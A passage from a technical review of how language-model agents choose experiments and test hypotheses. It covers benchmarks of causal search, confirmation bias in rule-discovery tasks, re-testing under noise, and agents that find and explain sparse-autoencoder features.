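2. Hypothesis discrimination: does it identify how these mechanisms differ?
3. Experiment design: does the proposed experiment test that difference?
4. Predictive reasoning: does the agent state what each mechanism would lead it to observe?

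GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored each step 0, 1 or 2. They graded 120 pieces of reasoning per model, and neither model's grades for its own reasoning counted.

All ten models did well on belief update, which only required reading a list of candidates that the environment had already scored. Most could also describe how the leading mechanisms differed. The models differed most in experiment design and predictive reasoning, and those with higher scores on these steps tended to identify more mechanisms. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.92 for design and 0.74 for prediction.

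In one example, two models considered the same four mechanisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an experiment with very little substrate because one of the mechanisms needs an extra molecule of it. It predicted that the reaction would stall under that mechanism and continue under two others, in which the catalyst only has to become active. Mistral Large 3 proposed adding some product to test whether the catalyst's activation was reversible, but product plays no direct part in the activation, and the model didn't specify which result would favour which mechanism.

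The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker for experiment design than for predictive reasoning. Two researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 of the pieces of reasoning that the AI graders had scored. For predictive reasoning, their rankings of the ten models correlated with those of the AI graders at 0.86 and 0.92. For experiment design, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the 95% interval for the lower one ran from −0.12 to 0.88. The two experts' agreement with each other on design was just as uncertain. The sample also contained no experiment design that both AI graders had scored 0, so it can't show whether they recognise a very bad experiment.

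The graders also judged only whether an experiment sounded well aimed, without seeing how much it revealed. This mattered when Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to follow the four steps explicitly. All nine wrote clearer predictions and got higher predictive reasoning scores, but they did not choose measurably better experiments. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and none was distinguishable from zero.

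### When the agent has to find the candidates

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) give the agent a broken system and no list of possible explanations. In their main test, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. In each experiment, it either measures 400 units as they are or changes some controls and measures 400 new units. They tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

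One greenhouse shows why the task is hard. Irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best rate is 25.6, which starves the plants of a nutrient, damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Three treatments relieve the damage without fixing its cause. Restoring the irrigation rate raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

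Chen and colleagues assign these roles to realistic names at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help the agent guess the cause. Each system has about 25 controls, and a repair may need up to three of them. With 25 controls, there are 19,650 ways to choose which to raise and which to lower, and the agent also has to find the right amounts.

An answer is accepted only if the agent's repair achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair and its account of the cause is largely correct. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted on 43% of the 54 systems in the main comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol's on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's on 17%. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were accepted on fewer than 4%.

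The simulator can evaluate any combination of controls, so Chen and colleagues could check every experiment as if it were the final answer and see where each search stopped. In the table, a lever is a control that acts on the hidden cause, and the numbers are percentages of systems in each model's first run.

| Model | Tested a lever alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended one | Also explained the cause |
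|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a relevant control in the right direction, but on about half of the systems they never ran a repair that worked. Their failed answers most often left out a second control or changed a control by the wrong amount. Claude Opus 5.5 failed at an earlier step on more systems, because it often didn't test a control on its own or changed it in the wrong direction. In some systems, the correlations in the initial data suggest the wrong direction, and only an experiment can reveal the mistake.

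Once an agent had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, but agents correctly explained only 55% of the working fixes. This matters for interpretability, where the goal is the explanation. An agent can find an intervention that changes a network's behaviour as intended and still be wrong about why it works.

When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model fixed more than 6% of the systems. The models usually failed because they repaired only one cause. They did equally poorly when a treatment helped one group of units and harmed another.

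A short script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then uses the remaining experiments to adjust the best one or two. On the full set of 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The script keeps all its data in memory, which makes its task easier, and it can't explain the cause well. Like the agents, it failed when there were two causes. On about half of these systems, methodically testing the most strongly correlated controls is enough, but some leading models don't do this reliably.

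### More experiments or a better memory

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of experiments for Claude Opus 5.5. In another variation, they kept the limit of 15 experiments but showed the agent its full history. Normally, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, and has to run code to look at older data. Brackets give 95% intervals for the change from the standard run, in percentage points.

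| Condition | Fix rate | Change | Accepted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experiments | 26% | −13 (−24 to −2) | 13% | −4 (−13 to +6) |
| 15 experiments | 39% | | 17% | |
| 30 experiments | 48% | +9 (−2 to +20) | 30% | +13 (+4 to +24) |
| 15 experiments, full history | 52% | +13 (+6 to +22) | 19% | +2 (−6 to +9) |

The fix rate rises with the number of experiments, but each experiment after the first 15 adds less. The interval for the increase at 30 experiments includes zero, so that increase may be due to chance. Letting the model see its full history raised the fix rate at least as much as doubling the number of experiments did. The extra experiments did more than the full history to raise the share of accepted answers, which require an explanation as well as a fix.

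Full history also raised the acceptance rate of GPT-6 Astra from 41% to 56% and of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 4% to 19%, but it made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol. However, results vary a lot between identical runs. In three such runs on the same systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rates were 43%, 22% and 31%.

In ORACLE, extra turns helped on only some kinds of function. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on easy circuits was 30% with 5 turns, 62% with 10 and 88% with 30. Yin and colleagues also allowed two attempts at each test question in the 30-turn runs, so the additional queries may not account for all of the gain. On hard ciphers, accuracy fell from 11% with 5 turns to 8% with 10 and 3% with 30, despite the second attempt.

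An agent can also have enough evidence and still give the wrong answer. In ACED-QUERY, a companion test, the question tells the agent which effect to measure or what kind of decision to make. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on turns, the agent had gathered strong evidence for the right answer in 35% of the failed attempts.

### Why the studies disagree

Yin and colleagues conclude that no model they tried adapts its strategy well, but Kuroki and colleagues find behaviour consistent with planning experiments around hypotheses. In ACED-REPAIR, the best model only matches a script. Comparing the conditions side by side makes these conclusions easier to reconcile.

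| Test | Most recent models | Possible answers | Who works out what the responses imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | mainly GPT-4o | open-ended | the model |
| ORACLE circuits | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | trillions | the model |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 20, all listed | the environment |
| ACED-REPAIR | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | over 19,000, before amounts | the model, with code |

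Newer models are generally better at choosing experiments. On the chemical systems, GPT-4o did worse than a plan fixed in advance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat that plan. The negative results for GPT-4o and for the models in ORACLE are therefore poor evidence about late-2026 models.

Model generation can't fully explain the difference, because some models did well in some tests and poorly in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from immediate feedback in ORACLE, yet it came second on the chemical systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on the chemical systems, but it recommended a working repair on only 2% of the systems in ACED-REPAIR's first run. It scored up to 90% on the main tasks in ACED-QUERY, where the question was already specified, and up to 100% on simpler yes-or-no questions.

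Help with inference probably accounts for much of this difference. In the chemical test, the model receives an updated score for every candidate after each round, so it can't misread the data or lose track of a hypothesis. In ACED-REPAIR, it has to extract the relevant comparison from hundreds of measurements, record it and retain it. The gains from providing the full history suggest that some apparently poor choices of experiment come from losing track of evidence.

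The number of possible answers also matters. With 20 listed mechanisms, almost any varied set of five experiments separates many of them, and the space-filling method already succeeds on 46.5% of the systems. Random experiments help little when there are thousands of possible repairs, and a procedure that set controls at random fixed only 8.3% of the 540 systems in ACED-REPAIR.

The studies also measure different things. Yin and colleagues withheld the responses to see whether they mattered, while Kuroki and colleagues always provided them. Beating the space-filling method shows that a model chooses good experiments, but not that it uses the responses, because a good fixed plan could also beat that method.

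An interpretability agent usually has to think of its own hypotheses and interpret its own results, as in ACED-REPAIR. But it can also use background knowledge, which ACED-REPAIR makes useless by design. For example, an agent that sees a feature fire on "kitten" has good reason to try "cat" next.

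## Confirming tests and needless repeats

An agent that sees a feature fire on "kitten" and then tries "cat" may learn nothing, because every hypothesis that predicted the first response may also predict the second. Psychologists have studied people's habit of choosing tests they expect to confirm their hypothesis since 1960, and in 2026 researchers measured the same habit in language models. A related habit is repeating a measurement when one was enough. Both habits use up queries that could have distinguished between hypotheses.

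### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote down other triples of numbers, gave a reason for each choice, and learned whether each triple fitted. The instructions were to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only when highly confident of it.

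The rule was "numbers in increasing order". Most students first thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried triples like 8, 10, 12. Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the answer was always yes. Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong the first time, and one never announced a rule.

Wason compared the students' triples with the reasons they had written down. The six successful students tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their reasons for every one that agreed, compared with 0.24 for the 22 others. The successful students also tried more triples before their first announcement, an average of 8 compared with 3.7, so the others both chose less informative queries and stopped too early. After learning that their rule was wrong, students still chose a next triple that fitted it more than half the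 time.

### When a positive test can expose a mistake

A positive test is a query on which the current hypothesis predicts a response, such as 8, 10, 12 for "up by two". A negative test is a query on which it predicts no response, such as 2, 4, 7. Many psychologists read Wason's result as evidence of "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that choosing positive tests is different from avoiding evidence against the hypothesis, because a positive test can prove a hypothesis wrong. Whether a positive test can do so depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, as the table shows for a student who believes the rule is "up by two".

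| True rule | The student's hypothesis is | Positive tests can disprove it | Negative tests can disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasing numbers | too narrow | no | yes |
| consecutive even numbers | too broad | yes | no |
| three even numbers | partly right | yes | yes |

Wason deliberately chose a rule from the first row. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers" instead, a student who used only negative tests would never have found the mistake.

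A short EIG calculation proves both cases. Suppose an agent gives its favoured hypothesis a probability of p and a single alternative 1 − p, and that both predict definite responses, so a query's EIG is the entropy of its response. If the alternative is broader, both hypotheses predict a yes to every positive test, so the response is certain and the EIG is zero. A negative test that only the alternative covers gets a yes with probability 1 − p, so

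EIG = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If the alternative is narrower, both hypotheses predict a no to every negative test, so those tests have zero EIG. A positive test that the alternative doesn't cover has the EIG given by the formula. With p = 0.8, the informative kind of test yields 0.72 bits in each case and the other kind yields nothing.

An agent usually has to consider both mistakes at once. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to C, the hypothesis that the cat feature responds to cats in any wording. The true hypothesis might instead be D, which is broader (any pet), or B, which is narrower (the word "cat").

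| Text | Test of C | Predict a yes | EIG if D has 0.2 and B has 0.1 | EIG if D has 0.1 and B has 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept on the bed | positive | B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| A kitten purrs | positive | C, D | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| A dog barks at the postman | negative | D | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| The train arrived late | negative | none | 0 | 0 |

The better test depends on which mistake is more likely. Neither kind of test is useful if all the hypotheses predict the same result. Telling an agent to "try to prove yourself wrong" therefore doesn't help if it responds by writing a text about trains and its hypotheses all agree on that text.

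Positive tests have a large advantage when the component fires rarely and the agent picks texts at random. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand and the agent's description also covers one in a thousand, but the two sets share only half their texts. A random text that fits the description disproves it half the time. A random text that doesn't fit disproves it about once in 2,000 tries. An agent can do much better than random picking by editing a text that activates the feature.

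Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task, by Tweney and colleagues, that made people much more successful. The experimenter labeled triples "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. A positive test of one hypothesis can be a negative test of another, so an agent with rival hypotheses can find its mistakes without trying to disprove any of them.

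### *Failing to Falsify*

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to eight language models, running three both with and without a reasoning mode. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 turns, the model guesses the rule, tests a new triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule. It never learns whether a guess was right, and the game counts as a success if any guess was.

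Another language model turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the next triple fits the guess. The I:C ratio is the number of incompatible tests, where the triple doesn't fit the current guess, divided by the number of compatible tests, where it does, counted up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means that four in five tests were compatible.

With the basic instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly used positive tests. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a ratio of 0.66.

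Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one property of the previous example and test a triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal is the DAX and MED version. The table gives success rates for the models that have a reasoning mode, with I:C ratios in brackets.

| Model | Basic instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
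|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

The average success rate rose from 42% to 56%, counting only these six models. Without a reasoning mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by the same amount.

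Think-in-Opposites didn't always save queries. Qwen3-32B needed an average of 10.8 tests in the games it won with the basic instructions, and 6.4 with Think-in-Opposites. The DeepSeek model's average rose from 8.1 to 10.1, perhaps because it now solved harder games too.

Models can also learn to test this way without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 72,000 tests that Qwen3-32B had chosen under Think-in-Opposites. The smaller model's success rate rose from 21% to 59% on rules that weren't in the training data, though part of this gain comes from copying a larger model. Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own tests.

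The effect of training partly carried over to a different task, in which the model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77%, but giving the untrained model the instruction raised it to 86%. The smaller model's gains on this task could be due to chance.

The I:C ratio explains only part of these results. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success from 33% to 41%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success by 9 points with almost no change in its ratio.

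In a further check, the three Qwen3 models received a list of 12 equally likely rules and could make four tests, the fewest needed to separate them. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger models, to about 2, but one model's success rate stayed at 79% and the other's rose only from 77% to 79%. When all the candidates are on a list, how evenly a test splits them matters more than whether it is positive or negative. The check was also lenient, since a model that named five different rules at random would have succeeded 42% of the time.

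Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and a positive test may be the right choice for those.

### FALSIFYBENCH

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, point out that Jhaveri and colleagues did not track how each guess related to the true rule. Their own benchmark uses rules about categories instead of numbers. The hidden rule might be "animals", while the three starting examples all come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates. The player proposes three more items, states the hypothesis it is testing, and learns whether the items fit. It can also submit a guess and learn whether it is right. A game ends with a correct guess or after 20 turns.

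Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without a reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 41%. The small GPT-5-Nano has a reasoning mode but succeeded in only 12%, so reasoning alone wasn't enough.

The share of positive tests, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call confirmation bias, strongly predicted failure. It was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without a reasoning mode. Across the 12 models, its rank correlation with success was −0.78. In a regression on all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models, the odds of success in a game with only positive tests were 0.016 times the odds in a game with none. By this estimate, if a game with 30% positive tests has an even chance of success, a game with 80% has about an 11% chance.

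The games' starting examples come from a narrow category, so players tend to begin with a hypothesis that is too narrow, and testing cases that fit the hypothesis can't disprove it. A player that always tested cases outside its hypothesis would have an advantage here but do badly if the hidden rules were narrower than its first guess. The benchmark therefore measures whether models recognise or happen to suit this kind of situation, and doesn't show that they would choose the right test in others.

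Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare the hypothesis with the true rule at every test. For nearly all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. The share of tests that disproved the current hypothesis was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to disprove their hypotheses less often, with a rank correlation of −0.94.

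After disproving a hypothesis, the player must still think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B disproved its hypotheses most often but did not have the highest success rate. In failed games, models more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule, and both kinds of test can disprove those. Many of these hypotheses were about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat had at least one hypothesis of this kind in 92% of its failed games.

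### Sixty noisy measurements

Repeating a measurement can also waste queries, but some repeats are worthwhile when responses are noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated laboratory called Wellocate to test how language models divide their measurements between new candidates and repeats. The task is to find the best of 160,000 protein variants, each represented by four letters. Only 7% of the variants work, and the simulator rejects orders for the others and prompts the agent for a replacement. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, or 60 in all. Each reading has a random error of about 7%, and about 15% of the measurements fail. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

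Karim and Keon compared five models with simple scripts. The "guessing" script re-tests its best candidate once per round and otherwise tries variants one letter away from it. The "model-guided" script estimates how much each letter adds to a candidate's value and uses these estimates to choose new candidates. The table shows results on an artificial landscape, where the starting candidate has a value of 6.87 and the best one has a value of 8.76.

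| Agent | Re-tests | Final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing script | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Model-guided script | 38% | 7.93 | | |

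The exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. The selection loss is the gap between the best candidate the agent measured and the one it named. The first three models chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing script, then usually named a candidate it had measured only once. All five models did worse than both scripts.

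The right number of repeats depends on the landscape. Karim and Keon also used data from two real proteins, with the letters scrambled so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The best candidates in these data differ by much more than the measurement error, and the best script used at most 1% of its measurements for re-tests. Every model used a larger share, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one of the proteins, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates per run of 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2.4.

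### Why three models kept re-testing

To test whether these models re-test candidates because they lose track of their results, Karim and Keon gave them a running summary with the number of readings, the average and the likely error for each candidate. The summary changed the share of re-tests by less than 5 percentage points, and the share went up for two of the three models. A note on how the landscape worked also had little effect.

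Giving the agent a list of ten untried candidates reduced re-testing much more, by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. Karim and Keon conclude that the models re-test because they run out of new candidates worth trying. However, a program ranks the listed candidates using the agent's earlier readings, so it also does some of the agent's work.

On the artificial landscape, the list helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 find better candidates, but their selection losses rose by about as much, so their final picks hardly improved. On the protein where they had measured few candidates, their final picks improved by more than three units, which closed most of the gap with the guessing script.

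Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more repeat tests. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the artificial landscape and used the last round to re-test its top three candidates. This recovered only about 23% of its selection loss, because by then the model had tested dozens of candidates just once each.

Noise can't fully explain the re-testing. When Karim and Keon removed the measurement error, the first three models still used roughly half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. The risk of rejected orders doesn't explain it either. In a separate one-round test, every candidate was valid and the models were told that readings were exact, but repeats still made up 24% of Claude Opus 4.7's choices, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 56% of DeepSeek V3.1's.

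These three models ran without reasoning in the main experiment. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 still re-tested 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82%. GPT-6.1 Sol is the only model of the five from the second half of 2026, and it re-tested much less, so the most extreme results may not describe newer models.

### Texts that the favoured description already predicts

The task in Wellocate is to find the best candidate, while an interpretability agent has to find the true hypothesis. Re-testing the leading candidate in Wellocate can directly improve the answer, because the answer is a candidate. But the text that activates a feature most strongly is not an explanation of the feature, and many explanations may fit it. The scripts' shares of 24% and 38% therefore don't show how often an interpretability agent should repeat itself.

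The results with exact readings carry over more directly. Submitting the same text to a network a second time has an EIG of zero, because the activation doesn't change. The two kinds of loss also have counterparts. An agent may never come up with the right description, or it may come up with it but report another. More readings of the same kind of text can help only with the second problem.

A paraphrase is the closest equivalent of a re-test, and it is often a positive test too. If the agent gives C a probability of 0.7, D 0.2 and B 0.1, and 10% of responses are flipped, then seeing the feature fire on "A kitten purrs" lowers the probability of B to about 0.01. Another sentence about a kitten now has an expected information gain of 0.03 bits, compared with 0.38 bits for a sentence about a dog. The agent could write ten more kitten sentences, get a yes to nearly all of them and become very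 confident, but the odds between C and D would stay the same.

Wellocate's list of untried candidates suggests a possible cause. An agent that is considering only one description can write little except texts that fit it, just as three of the models had few new candidates to order. If so, giving the agent rival descriptions should reduce these tests more than giving it a better record of past results, but Karim and Keon's experiments don't test this.

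An interpretability agent's first description may be too narrow or too broad, whereas a player of FALSIFYBENCH could safely assume that theirs was too narrow. MAIA's label based on a single underwater picture was probably too narrow, but a description of an SAE feature is too broad if it covers many texts that don't activate the feature. The agent therefore needs a positive test near the edge of its description, such as "kitten" instead of "cat", and a negative test just outside it, such as "dog" instead of "train".

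## What interpretability agents gain from more queries

Tests on real components provide little evidence that making more queries helps agents. In a comparison of ten agents, the best made about 5 requests per search, and one that made about 21 came sixth. Some studies find that an agent that experiments writes better explanations than a model that answers in one go, while others find no difference. The best evidence comes from studies that fix the number of queries or record where each search went wrong.

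### Choosing one feature out of 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan and colleagues give an agent a concept, such as cats or tax filing, and ask it to find the SAE feature that best represents that concept. There are 131,072 (2¹⁷) features to choose from, so if all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 17 bits of information, or at least 17 yes-or-no queries.

The agents get much richer responses. One kind of request returns the features that fire most on each text. Suppose an agent asks for the top 80 features on one Portuguese sentence and the right feature is among them. Telling 80 candidates apart takes only 6.3 bits, so a single text has provided almost 11 of the 17 bits needed to identify the feature. The other kind of request measures chosen candidates on new texts, which can separate those that remain, so a handful of requests could be enough.

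Each agent searched three times for each of 20 targets. The overall score averages three parts, measured on texts and prompts that the agent never saw:

- Rank compares how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept with how prominent a reference feature is.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates those texts from others.
- Steering measures how much of the concept appears in the model's output when the evaluators add the feature.

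| Agent | Requests | Different texts | Features tested | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.8 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.7 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 57.3 |
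| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.1 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 50.3 |

The reference features score 85.6. The top three agents are too close to rank, because their scores vary by up to about two points between runs. Across all 600 searches, requests averaged about 10 texts, although the limit was 64.

An agent's score has a rank correlation of 0.01 with its number of requests, −0.21 with the number of different texts, and 0.16 with the number of features tested. None of these stands out from chance, because with only ten agents a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between score and a general index of model ability, so the model's ability seems to matter far more than how much it searches.

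Each agent chose how many queries to make, so these figures don't show that extra queries are useless. An agent may keep searching because the search is going badly, and a better agent may need fewer queries to reach the same answer. Either could hide a real benefit. A fair test would give the same agent different query limits on the same tasks.

More requests also couldn't have closed the largest gap, which was between the best steering score of 31.5 and the reference features' score of 57.8. The agents' interface returns only activations, so they couldn't see how a candidate changes the model's output. Two features with similar activations can steer very differently, so an agent that sees only activations has to guess which one will work.

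### Contrasts that agents ran and misread

In the search for a cat feature, one contrast was enough to tell two features apart. Both fired at similar levels on "My cat sleeps on the windowsill", the candidate at 32.9 and the reference feature at 31.0. Claude Opus 5 then tried texts that contain the letters "cat" but no animal. On "Copycat killer", the candidate rose to 44.0 while the reference feature fell to 1.3. On "Catalytic converter", the candidate fired at 24.5 and the reference feature at 0. Opus 5 rejected the candidate because it judged that it detected the letters "cat", and submitted the reference feature.

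Opus 5 was right to reject the feature, but its explanation, that the feature responds to the letters "cat", is probably wrong. While searching for a Portuguese feature, Kimi K3 came across a feature with the same number in the same layer. It fired at 35.3 on an English text about a market and at 39.8 on the Spanish translation, and neither text contains those letters. If both tasks used the same SAE, as the benchmark's description implies, the feature responds to many kinds of text. Opus 5's contrasts ruled out the animal as the explanation, but to check the letters it also needed to test a text without them. The mistake did not affect the result because the task was to choose a feature, but it would have led to a wrong answer if the task had been to explain the rejected one.

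In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 made a good comparison but misread the result. It wrote the same passage, about a trip to a bakery, in Portuguese, Spanish and English, so that only the language changed. The feature it later submitted fired at 3.8 on the Portuguese, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. These readings were enough to reject it, since a Portuguese feature shouldn't fire most on English. The submission scored 13.9. Kimi K3 made the same comparison with its passage about the market. Its feature fired at 26.3 on the Portuguese, 1.8 on the Spanish and 0 on the English, and was the reference feature.

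GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for clinical symptoms. One of its control texts described a patient's job, family and habits but no symptoms. The feature GLM-5.2 favoured fired at 70.3 on this text, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. When the evaluators steered the model with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model began to write a patient's medical history.

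An agent can also choose a bad feature because its test texts are too alike. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a candidate feature for Portuguese that fired at 33.8 on a passage about Sunday mornings and at 0 on a request for a restaurant table. Sol dropped it because of the second text. In the run that Tan and colleagues examined, three other agents submitted this feature, and it had no effect when they used it for steering.

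Sol's search also exposed a weakness in the scoring. Sol found that the reference feature fires more on an English text about the Portuguese language (33.7) than on Sol's own Portuguese passage (21.0). It submitted a different feature that stayed at 0 on the English text and steered slightly better than the reference. But this feature responds only weakly to Portuguese, so its rank score was 4 out of 100 and its overall score was 64.2, against 95.0 for the reference. The activation score does not penalize the flaw Sol found, because none of the benchmark's control texts activates the reference feature as much as real Portuguese does. An agent can therefore score lower because its criteria for a good feature differ from the benchmark's.

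### Explanations that improve over several rounds

In these searches, the agents knew the concept and had to find a feature. Explaining a feature is the reverse problem, and three recent systems attempt it over several rounds.

*SAGE* has GPT-5 write a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right. Depending on how the feature responds, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. Its instructions call for at least two or three tests of each explanation, so the four it starts with require 8 to 12 texts. *SAGE* compares the results with one-shot explanations from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, on 120 features from three language models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same activating texts.

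Two scores measure how well an explanation describes a feature. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share that strongly activate the feature. For predictive accuracy, a language model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation at each token of unseen texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *SAGE* raised mean generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and mean predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 across all the layers tested.

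The first score probably rises more because it rewards narrow explanations. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". *SAGE* tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Nearly all sentences written from the narrower explanation will activate the feature, even if the feature also fires on something the explanation leaves out. Such omissions lower predictive accuracy, because the unseen texts come from a range of activation levels.

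The comparison also doesn't show how much the experiments themselves help, because *SAGE* considers several explanations and uses much more computing than one-shot labelling. A fairer baseline would write several explanations from the same ten texts and keep the best one without running new queries. In *SAGE*, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.648 with five initial explanations to 0.667 with fifteen. The paper doesn't report how accuracy changes from round to round.

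*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (ICLR 2026) focuses on SAE features that are hard to interpret. Its agents' explanations had 7.7% higher predictive accuracy than those from existing automatic methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to fire on tokens that express parallel concepts. Hard features leave the most room for improvement, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary ones. If the researchers picked features because their first explanations had scored badly, a second attempt would also tend to score better by chance.

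Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report gains per round for a third system, InterpAgent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. The agent starts from a one-shot explanation and revises it up to four times. It tests each version on 24 texts, some of which should activate the feature and some of which shouldn't, so five versions take 120 texts per feature. The versions are then ranked on seven measures, and the table shows how often each version came first.

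| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
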